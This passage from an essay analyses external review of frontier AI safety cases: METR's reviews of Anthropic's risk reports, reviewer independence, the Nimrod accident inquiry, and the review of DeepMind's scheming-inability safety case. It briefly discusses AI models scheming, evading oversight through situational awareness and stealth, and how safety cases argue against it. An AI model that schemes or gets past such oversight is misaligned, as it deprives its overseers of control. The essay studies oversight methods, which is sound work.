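| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Veto and redaction | Details in one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal critique, some data on the pace of research | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
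| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence |

METR got more access over time, but the public also had to take more of its review on trust. A second reviewer with the same access could reduce this problem by interpreting the evidence independently. Developers could also publish their theories even when they keep the evidence secret. For example, publishing the theory that AI research is an early proxy for weapons research would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, and outside weapons experts could examine it without seeing confidential documents.

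### Who chooses the reviewer?

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve those who do formal external reviews under its policy. The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, for example as a relative, partner or housemate. Anthropic also says a reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI companies.

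Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR's staff had to meet the legal independence standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

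Gyges is right that METR has little formal power. It can't stop a release, and it keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. But METR published serious criticism while Anthropic held a veto. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if either had never appeared. They would have a harder time telling whether METR softened its criticism to protect the relationship, because the published review wouldn't show what had been changed or left out.

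A reviewer may be more independent when it works with several developers at once. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication, although METR says it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

Reviews also tend to arrive late. Under its policy, Anthropic asks formal external reviewers to comment within 30 days, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve a report before the reviewers comment. METR's November review of the R&D section appeared almost four months after the date the report covers.

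### When is outside review compulsory?

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that outside researchers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

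These are rules a company has set for itself. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Legal requirements mostly concern testing and disclosure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, calls for independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A developer could satisfy both without asking an outsider to examine the theories in its safety argument.

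## Is there evidence that such reviews find real flaws?

There is little evidence on whether reviewers of safety arguments find flaws that matter, which lawmakers would want to know before making such reviews compulsory. One accident inquiry shows in detail how an untested belief can persist through an official safety case, and a few small studies look at what reviewers find and how they work.

### The Nimrod's untested theory

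On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway"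 because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

As a theory, this would say that an aircraft type which has flown for decades has no serious hazards left to find. It resembles the theory of failure-free testing, and a reviewer could have checked similar preconditions:

- **The aircraft has stayed the same.** Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. When work on the safety case began, the arrangement that probably caused the fire was only about 12 years old.
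- **Its use has stayed the same.** In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes how the RAF used its ageing Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s.
- **The record is clean.** Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

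Even a perfect record would have proved little. If engineers know only that a fleet has gone 30 years without a disaster, the chance that it will go another five without one is about 86 per cent. After 12 years without a disaster, the chance is about 71 per cent.

Nobody checked these preconditions, partly because nobody had to defend the belief as a claim. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that the task was to show from existing documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, but gave the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

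Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Unlike the people who wrote the safety case, Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had started, but they had listed the fire hazard as H73.

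This case supports testing theories less than it seems to, because the first thing missing was someone to read BAE's reports. Any reader would have noticed the open hazards without thinking about theories. But QinetiQ's failure does show that an independent adviser is no protection if nobody checks the adviser's work. The problem also wasn't confined to one aircraft. Haddon-Cave says that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. An expert witness had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

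### How much do reviewers agree?

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) took a step towards measuring how many flaws a competent reviewer would normally find, which an accident inquiry can't show. Two of them independently read three real safety cases, marked any reasoning that looked faulty, and agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies. The safety cases covered a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them in European airspace, a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and, in a preliminary case, the management of European airspace as a single system.

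| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 (1 later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Even this overstates their agreement, because the aircraft separation case repeatedly makes the same faulty inference. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If that inference counts only once, the case has 15 distinct problems, and the reviewers agreed on just one of them.

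A check of theories should catch some of these flaws. In the aircraft separation case, four premises were meant to show that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them were only claims that somebody had specified parts of the training. Both reviewers noticed that the single airspace case covered each region separately and left out the handover of aircraft from one region to the next. This is a missing side-claim, as in the seven-day cyberattack example.

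The overlap between reviewers also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If reviewer A finds a flaws, reviewer B finds b, and they have c in common, the estimated total is

a × b / c

For the single airspace case, the formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws in total, so about six would remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others are subtle, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

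Greenwell and colleagues expected to find fallacies, and they chose these three cases out of eight because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. They judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so nobody knows whether any of the 45 fallacies concealed a danger. They planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would search for flawed arguments, with only some of them given the new list of fallacies. This design is better because the researchers would know in advance which arguments were flawed.

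Practitioners depend heavily on review anyway. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. Their most common methods for gaining confidence were review (often by colleagues), raising defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. They complained that methods for assessing confidence create extra work, come with poor guidance, and give results that depend on who interprets them. Some doubted that the methods were trustworthy.

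Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may favour methods popular in their circle. Interviews can show which methods people use, but not whether those methods work. Experts disagree about what a successful reply to a defeater is worth. Some think it only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. Others think a claim that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. The second view seems right if the challenge had a good chance of exposing a false claim, but nobody has measured that chance.

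### The DeepMind review by the same standard

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a much fuller account of a review than these studies, but the review was a weak experiment. One team reviewed one safety case, with no comparison group and no independent list of the flaws it should have found. Bloomfield, who helped design the review and write the paper, also co-developed Assurance 2.0, so he had an interest in the method's success.

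The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed either. The two people who checked the logic started from different branches of the argument, so nobody can tell how many flaws both would have found independently. The team could easily have published a count of who noticed what on the first reading, because its members took separate notes.

The reviewers say that their structured method enabled them to find important concerns, but they report in an appendix that many of these were "immediately evident" in the first reading, at least when the team pooled its notes. It is hard to tell whether this counts against the method, because the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before and so was already partly applying it in the first reading. The reviewers also report that members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. Greenwell and colleagues similarly suspected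 that reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies than reviewer B because A knew more about logic. Choosing experienced reviewers may matter at least as much as the choice of method.

The later tests of Theory 1 seem to have turned suspicions into findings that DeepMind could check. A reader might suspect at once that "expert consensus" is too strong a label for two papers, but has to check the sources to discover that one of them describes failures that need no situational awareness. Likewise, anyone can doubt that oversight always stops employees from causing severe harm, but a named incident and an estimate of the losses make the doubt more convincing. A structured review also has a drawback, since the team never developed some of its early doubts, including whether the case should have considered a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability.

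Counting defeaters makes the review look more productive than it was. DeepMind had already raised ten of the twenty listed. Of the other ten, three make nearly the same point, that a model's surroundings may supply the awareness or stealth it lacks. Another is that the pass mark for the awareness tests is arbitrary, which DeepMind more or less admits. That leaves about seven new objections from four person-months of work. But the weight of each objection matters more than the number, and the list leaves out the historical counter-examples.

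The reviewers themselves think external review is valuable because it widens the range of challenges and reveals blind spots that a developer's own staff have come to accept. They say it can also lead to better design, for example through more realistic tests. It is unclear whether this happened at DeepMind. The company was able to comment on a draft, but the paper's main text reports no response. METR's 2025 review is better evidence on this point, because its questions led Anthropic to investigate further and correct its own report.

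### Did the reviewers ask too much?

DeepMind's reviewers took their adversarial approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Reviewers who set out to break a safety case risk holding it to a standard that no case could meet.

One of their counter-cases, which are organised arguments that the safety case fails, shows how this can happen. It makes six criticisms of DeepMind's use of tests, and any one of them, if strong enough, is meant to defeat the safety case. Suppose the safety case were sound and reviewers had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly upholding each criticism. If the errors were independent, they would reject the case 74 per cent of the time. In the same counter-case, the reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. They do not explain why a figure familiar from aviation is right for an AI model that a company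 uses internally, or say what period it should cover.

The reviewers reply that a counter-case shows only that the argument has not justified its conclusion, not that disaster will follow. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they think a risk of severe harm calls for strict standards. This is reasonable, but if every AI safety case would fail, the verdict can't help a company or regulator tell a good case from a bad one.

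Critical reviewers do not necessarily reject every safety case. Greenwell's two reviewers looked for fallacies and found almost none in the radioactive waste case, which both considered the most compelling of the three. DeepMind's reviewers could respond to the criticism that they are too strict by applying their method to a safety case they expect to pass.

Another objection is that the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case for one. If the case was only exploratory research, it is unfair to criticize DeepMind for omitting numerical risk targets and a formal record of hazards. The criticisms of Theory 1 apply either way, since a research paper also needs to support its premises. The reviewers acknowledge that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. They could review DeepMind's case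 this way only because the company was unusually open about its argument.

### Safety cases or risk reports?

Some critics think the safety case itself is the problem. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009 by Haddon-Cave. But according to Feakins and colleagues, it later considered and rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

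The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm AI developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's objection applies to AI safety cases, which developers mostly write at the end of development.

The choice of document matters less for testing theories than this dispute suggests. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR still found inferences in them that needed better support, such as the one from AI research to weapons research. A developer that only collects evidence also has to explain why the evidence is good enough. The document's name may change the question its writers start with. People who have to describe how an aircraft could catch fire are less likely to assume that it is safe.

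Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. That experience is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if researchers also adopt those industries' established techniques. The missing techniques include systematic hazard analysis, a hazard log that tracks each danger, and a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. *Lessons from External Review* finds many of the same gaps in DeepMind's case.

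This is a strong argument against borrowing only the name, but it doesn't show that the full set of techniques would be enough. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a standard graphical notation, which Feakins and colleagues cite as a sign of wide use. That is not evidence of success, and Haddon-Cave warns that elaborate diagrams can make weak arguments look convincing. Established practice led the Nimrod team to list the fatal hazard, but they misjudged it because they already believed that the aircraft was safe. AI developers therefore probably need both hazard logs to identify dangers and tests of theories to check the beliefs used to judge them.

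### An experiment with planted flaws

Researchers could measure the value of testing theories by planting known flaws in safety arguments. Experts would first repair a dozen short arguments until nobody could find anything wrong, and the researchers would then add flaws to some of them. Greenwell's list of 33 fallacies and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) could provide realistic examples. The planted flaws should include both flaws that concern theories, such as a citation that supports only a weaker premise, and flaws that don't, such as an error in arithmetic.

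The researchers would then assign reviewers at random to three groups and give them all the same amount of time:

| Group | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Free reading | Read the argument and list any problems |
| Structured review | Check every step and record defeaters |
| Structured review with theory tests | Do the same, and also state the theories, look for counter-examples and check the citations |

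The comparison between the second and third groups matters most because it separates the value of testing theories from the value of being systematic. People who do not know which group a reviewer was in should grade the results. They should count false alarms as well as the flaws found, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Some arguments must therefore contain no planted flaws.

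Such a study need not be very large. Suppose structured review finds 40 per cent of the planted flaws and the theory tests raise this to 60 per cent. If each reviewer examines arguments containing ten flaws, about 18 reviewers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This allows for a modest tendency for reviewers who find one flaw to find others. At two days per reviewer, the three groups would need 108 working days, compared with about 78 for the DeepMind review.

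But researchers can plant only flaws they understand, and the most dangerous flaws in an AI safety case may be ones nobody has thought of. A second study could ask reviewers to judge old safety cases from other industries without knowing the outcomes. Some of the cases would be for systems that later had serious accidents. If testing theories works, the reviewers should find worse problems in those cases than in the others. A case as famous as the Nimrod's would be hard to disguise.

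Frontier AI has too short a history for a study of that kind. A developer could instead give its next safety case to two teams and ask each to submit its findings before seeing the other's. The overlap between their findings would give a first estimate of how many flaws both had missed, and the developer would also get a second review.
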